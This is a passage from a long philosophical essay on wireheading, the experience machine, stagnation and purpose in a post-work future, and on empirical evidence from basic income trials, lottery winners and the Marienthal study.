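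Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives differed in pleasure as well as in whether they were real. He told 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time 73 chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

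In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a less strange offer, a pill, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world, so she can still talk to her real friends, though her feelings may no longer suit what is happening to her friends.

| Study | Choice | Chose reality, or refused the pill |
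|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a briefly described machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take an experience pill | 47% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a rich life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris chooses; the machine is much more enjoyable | 45.5% |
| Rowland | Boris chooses; both lives are equally happy | 90% |

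Status quo bias probably explains some, but not all, of these results. About 84 per cent of Weijers's students chose to stay in reality. If people cared only about staying where they were, about the same share of those who believed they were in a machine should choose to stay there, and only 16 per cent should leave. But 41 per cent of De Brigard's students chose to leave for an unfamiliar life. The comparison is rough, because the samples were small and the wording differed, but it is consistent with a real preference for reality.

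An earlier experiment by Weijers measured the effect more directly. He asked some students about a Boris who had already spent half his life in a machine and others about a Boris who had never been in one. About 60 per cent of the first group (75 of 124) chose the machine, compared with 48 per cent of the second (45 of 93). The 12-point difference is moderate and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

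Staying in a simulation can also be rational. Weijers notes that Smith, an earlier critic, objected that De Brigard's cases treated relationships unevenly, and that Smith's own experiments suggested this exaggerated the status quo bias. Someone who learns that her life is a simulation may reasonably refuse to give up everyone she has ever loved for a house in Monaco.

Rowland's result is the best evidence that reality matters to people, but the Encyclopedia calls it badly flawed because participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself. This is a fairly good reply, though a choice between equally happy lives can't show how much reality matters. Even someone who was 95 per cent sure of hedonism should choose the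 real life, because it is just as happy and might be better.

Rowland thinks many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight. That would explain why they choose reality when happiness is equal and divide almost evenly when the machine is much more enjoyable. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) similarly treats people's answers as calculations about trade-offs rather than direct intuitions about what is good for someone.

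Later studies have not settled the matter. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Löhr found that philosophers answered only slightly more consistently than other people. Some people without philosophical training refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. This is a difficulty for anyone drafting a floor, because they are always deciding for strangers. De Brigard still defends his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion to the explanation and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

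None of these cases tests wireheading itself, because the machines offer novels, friendships and adventures as well as pleasure. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that they therefore fail to test hedonism properly, since a person could enter Nozick's machine in pursuit of beauty or philosophy. When she asked people about a universal machine that supplies pure pleasure instead, they widely rejected it. This is the closest evidence about the wireheading future, and it suggests that many people who would accept a varied simulated life would still refuse a pleasure implant.

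It is still evidence about people who don't have an implant. If status quo bias makes us reluctant to enter a machine, it will also make wireheads reluctant to leave one, so neither we nor they are neutral judges.

### Wanting without liking

The popular picture of wireheading comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain places, some rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments, rats kept choosing the current even when it meant going without food. Many people concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centre and that the rats were in bliss.

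But pressing a lever shows how much a rat wants something, which may not match how much it likes it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues looked for signs of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge's group destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that drive them to seek food. The rats would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips normally when someone put sugar in their mouths.

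Wanting can also increase without liking. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to make rats eat eagerly, but the rats' faces showed no more enjoyment of the food and, if anything, slightly more disgust. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an online essay, describes mice with raised dopamine levels that work harder for sweet food but do not seem to like it any better. In people, the amount of dopamine a drug releases corresponds well to how much they say they want more of the drug, but not to how much they say they like it.

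Olds and Milner's rats may therefore have felt something closer to craving than to bliss. Some of the electrodes may well have produced pleasure too, but the rats can't report what they felt, and their lever-pressing doesn't show whether they felt pleasure.

This matters for the wireheading future because a badly designed implant could make people desperate to keep it without making them happy. If they refused to have it removed, an observer might take that as proof of how good it felt. The floor's rules on consent would then protect a condition that even hedonists consider worthless. Hedonists therefore have their own reason to want a check on how wireheads feel that doesn't rely on what they ask for.

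Berridge's work does not rule out engineered bliss. His group also found small areas in rats' brains, about a cubic millimetre each, where opioid drugs increase the signs of liking sugar. A future engineer who understood the human equivalents might build an implant that people really enjoyed, and the philosophical question is about that kind of implant.

### The hedonist's defence

Hedonists can defend the implant by explaining why most people wrongly reject it. According to the Encyclopedia, Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to have nothing to do with pleasure. We might have come to want contact with reality because people who keep in touch with it usually end up happier. That desire would then persist even in the imaginary case of the implant, where it no longer makes us happier.

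This depends on a strong claim about motivation, and the refusal to plug into the experience machine looks like a counterexample. The Encyclopedia describes a weaker version as plausible, since people often avoid a small immediate distress even when this means losing a larger later benefit, such as when they put off going to the dentist. Some people may refuse simply because the thought of plugging in upsets them, even though Nozick tells them to disregard that.

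Roger Crisp, a hedonist, considers the hardest version of the case, in which two lives feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries; in the other, she only seems to. Hedonism implies that the lives are equally good for her, although most people think the real one is better. Crisp suggests that we may value accomplishment because of customs that our distant ancestors never examined. Critics can reply that evolution also explains why we value pleasure. Hedonists usually answer that we know pleasure is good from feeling it, but have no such direct knowledge of the value of accomplishment.

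Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think we admire the real scientist's life more because she helps other people, and mistake this moral admiration for a judgement about what is good for her. We could test this by imagining two hermits who work on a proof that nobody else will ever see. One proves the theorem and the other only believes he has. Anyone who still thinks the first hermit has the better life must have some reason other than his contribution to the world. Rowland told people to ignore the effects on others, and they still preferred reality, though survey respondents can't always follow such instructions.

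If the hedonist's defence succeeds, the wireheading future could be far better than the present, provided the pleasure is real and the machines are reliable. A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure might still refuse an implant for a while because, as the Encyclopedia observes, she could do more good by staying unplugged and persuading two other people to plug in. This reason disappears in the wireheading future, where nearly everyone has already plugged in and machines look after them.

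Hedonists who want to maximise total pleasure may not be content with wireheads either. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advanced technology could produce pleasure without anything we would recognise as a life. Engineers might simulate someone accepting a marriage proposal, over and over, because simulating the whole relationship would use far more computing power. If a butterfly's delight in a marigold gave the most pleasure per unit of computation, these hedonists would fill the universe with that. The happiness machines that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe would be easier to recognise as beings than either of these simulations.

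A hedonist can avoid this conclusion by saying that pleasure matters because it benefits someone, so there is no reason to manufacture it for its own sake. Pleasure can benefit the wireheads, who are people, but perhaps not a looped moment. But if she adds that pleasure counts only as part of something like a human life, she has to explain why. She will probably appeal to memory, plans or relationships, and may then be giving those things the independent value that hedonists deny they have.

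### Happiness that still rises and falls

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering but rejects wireheading as the method. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, first published online in 1995, he proposes using biotechnology to raise everyone's normal level of well-being while still letting it vary. If an ordinary person's mood now ranges from −10 to +10, for example, it might later range from +70 to +100. A disappointment would bring someone down to +75, still wonderful by present standards.

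The variation matters because feelings carry information. A person who felt equally blissful whatever happened would have little reason to take her hand off a hot stove or apologise to a friend. Pearce thinks people could still respond to setbacks and criticism if some kinds of happiness felt noticeably less good than others. They could also keep their own projects, because the range of their feelings can change without changing their preferences. Someone who prefers Mozart to pop music could still prefer it while enjoying both more.

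Some people already live near the upper end of the human range of happiness and still work, marry and take an interest in the world, which suggests that being very happy doesn't make people passive. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with rare mutations, feels almost no pain or anxiety. She has led an active life, including a career as a teacher, but has sometimes realised that she was burning herself only when she smelled the burning. Her case suggests that people can do without much of the suffering but still need some signal to warn them of harm. Nobody knows whether small differences between great pleasures would be enough of a warning.

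Most objections to wireheading do not apply to Pearce's proposal. The people he describes remain active and in contact with reality, and they can have all the goods on a perfectionist's list. People in distress might claim either his treatment or the implant under principle 7. His proposal shows that a perfectionist can oppose the implant without holding that people need misery.

The remaining worry is that such happiness might not fit a person's circumstances. In 1989 Nozick wrote that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". If a woman's child dies and her mood falls only to +70, her feelings may seem wrong for the occasion, even if she misses him. Pearce can reply that she would still weep, remember him and change her life because of his death, but without agony. Many bereaved parents would probably refuse this, but they might also hesitate to insist that everyone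 after them suffer as they did.

### Goods that count only when enjoyed

Parfit suggested in 1984 that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have only half of the truth. On this view, a person lives well by both taking part in worthwhile things, such as knowledge, love or the appreciation of beauty, and wanting or enjoying them, and neither has any value without the other. Shelly Kagan has since explored a version in which well-being consists in enjoying the good.

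This hybrid view explains why the implant seems so bad without treating pleasure as trivial. The wirehead takes no pleasure in anything worthwhile, so on a strict version of the view his centuries of bliss do him no good. A scholar who hates every hour of her work is in the same position, because she takes no pleasure in what she knows. A world of miserable scholars would therefore be as degraded as a world of wireheads, although it would look much better on a plain list of goods.

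The strict version goes too far. A warm bath or a joke seems to make someone's day slightly better even if it has no higher value, and morphine seems to help a hospice patient even if she does nothing worthwhile with the relief. A more plausible version gives simple pleasures and the relief of pain some value on their own, and gives much more to the enjoyment of worthwhile things. The wirehead's life then has some value, perhaps a great deal over several centuries, but less than the life he could have had. How much less depends on how many years of simple pleasure make up for one good friendship, and the hybrid view does not determine that number.

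The Nozick customer who seems to have friends is harder to classify, because she enjoys what she takes to be friendship but the friends don't exist. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, warns that Nozick's example has more complex implications than people usually realise. Many philosophers accept the requirement in her title, that nothing can benefit a person unless it affects her experience in some way. It helps to explain the complexity, because someone can accept it and still deny that experience is all that matters. On the hybrid view, a real friendship would benefit the customer only if she enjoyed it, and her present enjoyment doesn't benefit her fully because her friends aren't real.

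For the same reason, Pearce's proposal could appeal to a hybrid theorist more than to anyone else. If people have real friends and absorbing work but are too anxious or depressed to enjoy them, raising their mood would let them benefit much more from both. An implant that raised their mood but ended the friendships and the work would waste the improvement, because they would no longer have those things to enjoy.

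## Stagnation and purpose when nothing needs doing

People can be happy, have real friends and enjoy their work in a civilisation that has stopped developing. Their happiness doesn't settle whether the civilisation has lost anything by stopping, or what their work is worth if a machine could do all of it better.

### Two kinds of permanent failure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named futures of this sort in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined them in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches that point. It may collapse for good, repeatedly collapse and recover, or level off, which Bostrom called plateauing. Under flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and irreversible.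 For example, unconscious machines might replace people, leaving advanced technology that benefits nobody. Bostrom counted both as existential catastrophes, alongside extinction.

The comfortable civilisation whose communities all settle on the same old technology is a case of plateauing. The wireheads may be a case of flawed realisation, but a hedonist would deny it. Because Bostrom defined stagnation by technology, his categories can give odd results. If a people kept simple machines while their music and moral understanding improved for a million years, he would have to call their history a catastrophe. Yet a people who reached technological maturity and never wrote another poem would not have stagnated in his sense. He emphasises technology because a technologically mature civilisation could support vastly more good lives. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research,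 calls his definitions "techno-utopian".

### Growth without progress, and progress without growth

John Stuart Mill thought a society could be better off in the stationary state, in which wealth and population no longer increase. Earlier economists had dreaded it. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill wrote that he disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of people always trying to get ahead, and he thought they would be more likely to improve the art of living once they stopped. He thought machines could improve too, as long as people used the gains to work shorter hours.

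Mill feared a static culture. In *On Liberty* he described China as a gifted civilisation that custom had kept unchanged for thousands of years. He was badly wrong about Chinese history, but his argument against custom doesn't depend on that example. If people develop judgement by making choices, as he thought, those who merely follow custom leave that capacity unused. A static culture would therefore waste human capacities even if everyone in it was content.

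How much a stagnant civilisation wastes depends on why it is static. Its people may still develop their reason by learning the old books, but they leave their capacity to originate things unused. That is a waste if they stopped looking while there was still a lot to find, but not if they have already found everything within human reach. A halt in moral understanding is worse, because any mistake that nobody has noticed yet harms other people.

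In *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, Bostrom (2024) is not very worried about running out of things to discover. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes, he compares a civilisation that can grow no further to a living kaleidoscope, whose rules stay fixed while its patterns keep changing.

The young Mill was less confident. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us* mentions his depression at the thought that there might not be enough music to keep everyone happy. He explained in his *Autobiography* that notes combine in a limited number of ways, few of them beautiful. A rough calculation (not Mill's) shows how much depends on the share that are beautiful. Twelve notes with three possible lengths give 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 million billion, ten-note melodies, which would take more than a billion years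 to hear at ten seconds each. If only one in a million is beautiful, the beautiful ones would last about 1,160 years. Longer pieces would add many more, but someone who lived for thousands of years might still have reason to worry.

### Boredom in a very long life

Medicine good enough to satisfy principle 7 might one day extend lives that far. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that such a life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who is 342 years old and bored with everything. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, sets out Williams's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

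1. Some desires apply only if we are going to live anyway, such as the desire to have a tooth filled. Others give us a reason to go on living, and Williams called these categorical desires.
2. A person's character limits the range of experiences she will seek.
3. In a long enough life she will have had all of them, and she will be bored.
4. She could escape by losing her memories and starting again, but the new life would have too little to do with what she now wants from survival.

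Thomas Nagel replied that he couldn't imagine ever becoming bored with life, and wondered whether Williams simply bored more easily. Greene thinks exchanges like this rely too much on imagination, and looks for ways to prevent boredom instead. Medication for depression changes the brain without turning the patient into someone else, so a future treatment for boredom might do the same. Forgetting could also help, because people get bored with repetition only when they remember the earlier occasions. If memories fade gradually, as they do now, a person could keep the same character and still find old pleasures fresh, especially if she left a few hundred years between repetitions. Some people would need less help, such as the person Greene describes who is content to walk at dawn, work in the garden and drink a glass of wine at sunset.

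These replies deal well with boredom as an unpleasant feeling, but they do less for a perfectionist. A mathematician with a fading memory could enjoy rediscovering the same theorem every three centuries, but she would know no more after the tenth time than after the first. A drug that prevented boredom might also remove one of her reasons to look for something better. Even so, Williams's argument is not a serious objection to the stagnant civilisation, because as long as people there die and children are born, somebody is always reading the old books for the first time.

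### Losing a job and losing the point of effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that machines can do everything people need done, and do it better. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that Bostrom separates two resulting problems. In one, shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but still have plenty to do for themselves. A former accountant can get fit, learn Italian and redecorate her kitchen. For this problem, Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that educates people for hobbies, conversation, art, sport and spiritual life.

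Under deep redundancy, these private projects lose their practical point as well. You would not need to exercise if tiny robots could condition your body while you slept, or to study Italian if a machine could edit it into your brain. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to the exoskeleton that gives an insect its shape, and asks what would give our lives structure without them.

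His answer has several layers, which The Independent reports under his own name for them, "five rings of defence":

- pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly
- rich experience, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a truth
- activity that people value for its own sake
- artificial purpose, which people create by choosing a goal and limiting how they may reach it
- social and cultural ties, which give people reasons to do things themselves

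The first two layers require no effort, so a person who had only these would be as passive as a wirehead, though she would enjoy better things. On the hybrid view of well-being, her enjoyment of beauty would still be a major improvement on the implant. Games supply much of the third and fourth layers.

The last layer is more promising, because it can give people purposes they haven't simply made up. Suppose a bride wants her brother to write his own wedding speech. A machine might write a funnier one, but it couldn't give her what she wants. Families and traditions create many demands like this. Bostrom thinks such "quiet values" are already there, but urgent problems now keep us from noticing them.

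He also suggests that friends could deliberately give each other purposes, an idea Astral Codex Ten finds a little gimmicky. For example, one person could arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber someone to save. The criticism seems fair, since the sadness exists only to give someone a task. But the bride's wish needs no such arrangement, and it would lose its force only if people came to prefer the company of machines so strongly that they no longer wanted anything from one another.

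Some philosophers would say that all five layers still leave life short of meaning. Thaddeus Metz argues that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fail this test, but asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. Hammerton replies that Bostrom doesn't show how to weigh one source of value against another, which he would need to do before claiming that wonderful experiences make up for lost meaning.

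### What games are worth

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his full definition, the player pursues a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching it, such as dropping the ball in by hand, and the player accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would gladly use one.

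Suits thought that games would be the main activity in a utopia where people could get everything useful without effort. One of his characters could summon houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill.

The definition also separates two cases in a future where people are busy but machines do everything that matters. A committee member who thinks the town depends on her vote is mistaken, and isn't playing a game. If she knows that a machine manages the water supply and still debates it for the sake of debating, the debate has become a game. Whether that is good enough depends on what games are worth, the subject of Hurka and Tasioulas's 2006 exchange, *Games and the Good*.

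Thomas Hurka argues that difficulty is good in itself. Building up a successful business is an achievement, while tying a shoelace is not for most people, and he thinks this is largely because building a business is harder. He adds that it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good. A golfer who accepts the rules because they make golf hard therefore gains both from the difficulty and from loving it.

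Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a related account, in which an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes its result. Difficulty means intense effort, and competence requires people to understand how their actions bring about the result, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Bradford is a perfectionist about achievements because she thinks they are valuable for exercising the will and reason.

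John Tasioulas thinks Hurka has the explanation backwards. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge 2021) describes his example of Joe, who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in as many lawns as he can. He counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and remembers every total. This is extremely difficult, but Tasioulas sees almost nothing valuable in it. If Joe did it for fun in his spare time, with friends, being good at it might start to look like an achievement. Tasioulas concludes that difficulty matters only when something else makes the activity worthwhile, and that in games this is usually play. Play also explains the value of bingo and lunchtime football better than achievement does.

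Hurka can partly answer this, because he allows that achievements made up of the same repetitive task may have little value. But if Joe counted grass on Mondays, bricks on Tuesdays and clouds for the rest of the week, the variety wouldn't make his counting much more valuable. Ridge himself thinks that play sometimes explains the value of achievement in a game, and that in other cases achievement makes the play more valuable.

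On Tasioulas's account, playing a game of local politics with friends could be a good part of life, but spending sixty joyless years in a stamp-sorting league might be worth very little.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, weightlifting would mostly test who never missed a session. This is a better objection to competition than to play, since a child can enjoy running down a hill that thousands of children have run down before.

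### A proof that a machine has already found

Suppose a machine has published a correct proof of an important theorem. Amina knows the proof exists but doesn't look at it, and after three years she finds her own. She derives the theorem from two intermediate results, each of which rests on two smaller ones.

In Hurka's simple model for cases like this, each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal she achieves as a means to it. Amina's four smallest results are worth one unit each, the two intermediate results are worth three each, and the theorem is worth seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected results would be worth only seven. Hurka values knowledge in the same way, so if Amina understands how the parts of her proof explain the theorem, she gains another 17 units. If she just asked a machine whether the theorem was true, she would get one unit of knowledge.

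| View | Reading the machine's proof | Finding her own | What she loses because the machine was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Any pleasure it gives her | Any pleasure it gives her | Nothing, unless it spoils her fun |
| Hurka | Knowledge, and some achievement if the proof is hard to follow | Knowledge and a large achievement | The extra value of producing a good that would not otherwise exist |
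| Bradford | Some achievement, if it takes intense effort | A large achievement | Nothing |
| Tasioulas | Little achievement, but perhaps valuable understanding | An achievement, if play or understanding makes the work worthwhile | Little, if she works for the sake of play or understanding |
| Metz | Little | Little, unless her proof helps other people | Most of the meaning |
| Aristotle | Full value when she contemplates the truth | Full value when she contemplates the truth | Nothing |

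Aristotle's verdict depends on a distinction between two kinds of activity, which Hurka explains with the example of driving to Toronto. The drive aims at being in Toronto and ends on arrival, whereas contemplation aims at nothing beyond itself and can continue indefinitely. Aristotle assumed that activities like the drive get their value from their result. He also thought that people who know the truth spend their time more pleasantly than those still looking for it. On his view, the machine would therefore have saved Amina three years. Hurka rejects Aristotle's assumption, and most mathematicians who have enjoyed solving a problem would probably agree with him.

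Mathematicians also admire some rediscoveries. G. H. Hardy estimated that about two thirds of Srinivasa Ramanujan's best work in India repeated results that Europeans had already published. Hardy thought this a tragic waste of Ramanujan's talent, but it didn't lower his opinion of the talent.

The loss that Hurka identifies is real, but its size varies. He thinks Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because Mandela's struggle was equally difficult and also freed people. Scientists, however, often make discoveries that someone else would soon have made. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently, so biologists would not have waited long for the theory without Darwin. A scientist who loses the chance to be first may therefore lose less than it seems, while a farmer whose family no longer needs his crop loses a larger part of what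 made his work matter.

A minimal guarantee that ends poverty and oppression also removes the chance to achieve something by overcoming them, but nobody should keep people hungry to preserve that chance. Hurka thinks a utopia could still be better overall. He recalls G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, even if such compassion is very good.

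### Keeping up, playing or giving up protection

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher describes two ways people could respond to machines that outdo them. In a cyborg utopia, they would merge with technology to stay useful. In a virtual utopia, they would leave the useful work to machines and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes activities. A chess club in a church hall is virtual in Danaher's sense, even though it involves no headsets or simulations.

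Danaher prefers the virtual utopia. He worries that cyborgs would extend the competition of working life to their own bodies and depend on whoever supplied the technology. The cyborg route has an advantage for anyone who agrees with Metz, since enhanced people might still produce value that would not otherwise exist, but they would have to keep improving as fast as the machines. Enhancement could also reduce achievement on Bradford's account, because an upgraded Amina might prove her theorem with little effort. She would need harder problems, and at technological maturity there might not be enough of them. Principle 12 would let people choose either route.

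A third possibility is to bring back real danger. Astral Codex Ten highlights Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without utopian technology, where a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. The review adds the possibility of farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails. These zones would restore real needs, but they are hard to reconcile with a floor that holds for everyone. The twelve principles might let adults decline medical care or food, but the climber could change her mind as she lay dying, and children in the village would never have agreed to go hungry. If rescuers must come for both, nobody in the zones faces quite the danger that was supposed to give their efforts a point.

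### Aristotle's gods and Aristotle's leisure

Aristotelians, who think flourishing depends on what people do, can find support in Aristotle for both hope and alarm. Near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks what virtuous acts the gods could perform. He answers that they can't be brave, because they face no dangers, or generous, because they have nobody to give to, so the only activity left to them is contemplation. People in a world of abundance, with few occasions for courage or generosity, would be in much the same position.

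Just before this, however, Aristotle says that happiness seems to depend on leisure, by which he means time for the best activities. We work to have leisure, he says, as we fight wars to live in peace. He thought it absurd to work hard all one's life for amusement, so he would not have admired Suits's utopia. On this passage alone, machines that did all the work would give everyone the leisure that Aristotle thought only a few could have.

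The passages are compatible if contemplation is the best human life, but few people would want to do nothing else. Ober and Tasioulas, who count friendship and self-government among the activities that make a life good, couldn't accept that solution either. A better one comes from the *Politics*, where Aristotle sorts the virtues by when people need them. Courage and endurance are for work, philosophy is for leisure, and justice and self-control are for both. He thinks people need justice and self-control most in good times, because war forces them to behave well while prosperity tends to make them arrogant. People in the Islands of the Blest, the paradise of Greek poetry, would need these virtues more than anyone else.

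The gods are therefore a poor model for people in a world of abundance, who would have more free time to be unjust or greedy. Aristotle praised Sparta for taking education seriously, but blamed its lawgivers for training citizens only for war. He says that once the Spartans had won their empire and were at peace, they lost their edge like unused iron, because nobody had taught them how to live at leisure. If he is right, a guarantee of material security needs to come with an education in using free time. However, studies of people without work are better evidence of this than Sparta's fate.

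## What people do when their needs are met and machines do the work

Nobody has lived in a society where everyone is secure and machines do all the work, so no study can show directly whether its people would drift into degraded lives. Researchers have studied parts of that situation separately, by following people who received money they didn't have to earn, people who lost their work, and people who rely on AI for thinking or company.

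### Money without conditions

Studies in four rich countries followed people who received substantial sums of money with no conditions. The table gives some results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a person from the middle of a group to about its 60th percentile.

| Country | Who received money | Amount | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
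|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 low-income adults | $1,000 a month for three years | 1 to 2 fewer hours a week | Higher in the first year only |
| Germany | 107 adults living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change | Life satisfaction up 0.43 SD, sense of purpose up 0.25 SD |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed adults | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in a year | More satisfaction, less mental strain |
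| Sweden | Lottery winners | Mostly under $1 million | Modest, lasting fall in earnings | Life satisfaction up 0.037 SD per $100,000, with no clear change in happiness |

The American trial came partly from concern about AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often said that people may need a basic income as AI replaces them at work. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared the recipients with 2,000 people who were randomly assigned to get only $50 a month.

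The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. Recipients and their partners cut their working hours by about the same amount, and recipients spent the largest share of their extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Phone diaries showed no clear change in time with friends or children. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but no more likely to start one. Those in their twenties may have studied more, though the difference was not statistically significant.

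Of the four results, this one comes closest to what perfectionists fear, because the extra free time led to no clear gain in learning or friendship. But the recipients gained only an hour or two a week, and rest is a sensible use of that time for someone in a low-paid job. The diaries also didn't record how well people did each activity.

Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, report much better results from Germany, where they compared the 107 recipients with 1,580 people who got no payments. Recipients felt more autonomous, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. They saved about a third of the money and gave away 7 to 8 per cent. Eighteen months after the last payment, their gain on a combined index of mental health and well-being was still 0.36 SD, compared with 0.38 SD during the trial.

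A companion paper, *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), found no change in employment and a small rise in enrolment in training or education. DW reports that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, but more of them changed jobs.

Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments worked better because each recipient controlled the whole sum. The American payments went to households with about three members on average, and German recipients could also rely on nearly universal health insurance. If this explanation is right, it favours floors like the twelve principles, which promise resources to each person. However, the German study had only 107 recipients, all of whom had applied to take part and reported their own well-being.

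Before the German trial, both the public and academic experts greatly overestimated how much recipients would withdraw from work, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026). That is a reason to be wary of confident predictions that comfort makes people idle.

Finland's basic income experiment covered only people who were already unemployed. The national social insurance agency, Kela, randomly chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 from those receiving its unemployment benefit and used everyone else on the benefit as the control group (Tietotarjotin, *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*). The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) warns that a 2018 change in the rules for unemployed people makes the employment effect hard to interpret. The well-being results come from a survey that only about 31 per cent of recipients and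 20 per cent of the control group answered, and contented recipients may have been more likely to reply.

Silicon Republic reports that Kari Hämäläinen, chief researcher at Finland's VATT Institute for Economic Research, concluded that neither money nor bureaucracy kept some of these people out of work. An income floor might have little effect on whether they work.

The Swedish evidence covers a much longer period. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, to avoid influencing people's answers. They estimated that a $400,000 prize would raise life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and found no sign that the gain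 faded.

Most of that gain seems to come from satisfaction with money. Winners may also have been more satisfied with their spare time, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero. So winners judged their lives to be better without clearly feeling better from day to day. This would matter more to someone who equates well-being with satisfied preferences than to a hedonist.

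Lottery winners also kept working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, estimate that each dollar of unearned income lowers a person's lifetime earnings by about 17 cents if received at age 20 and 4 cents if received at 60. Few prizes were large enough to replace a career, and only eight of the well-being survey's respondents had won more than $1 million.

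Lottery winnings affected men's and women's relationships differently. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) report in *Fortunate Families* that men who won were more likely to marry and have children, and probably less likely to divorce. Women who won were more likely to divorce in the short run, but not in the long run. A woman who can finally afford to leave a bad husband may be much better off, so the rise in divorce doesn't necessarily mean that the money harmed these women.

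### Losing the job as well as the wage

The textile factory that supported most families in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, closed around 1930. For *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their research team collected records of how people spent their days, timed how fast they walked down the main street and counted loans from the workers' library. Borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Unemployed men walked slowly, stopped often and could account for little of their day. Women, who still had households to run, walked faster and stopped less.

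The village is a strong example for perfectionists, because the villagers had free books and plenty of time but read less than before. At least as far as the library was concerned, the village would have satisfied Principle 8. But the villagers were also very poor, with benefits that were much lower than their old wages and eventually ran out. The researchers also had no comparison village, so the study can't show how much of the apathy came from having no work and how much from hunger or fear of the future.

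Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Bohmann and colleagues think their German recipients did well partly because they kept their jobs and so kept these benefits.

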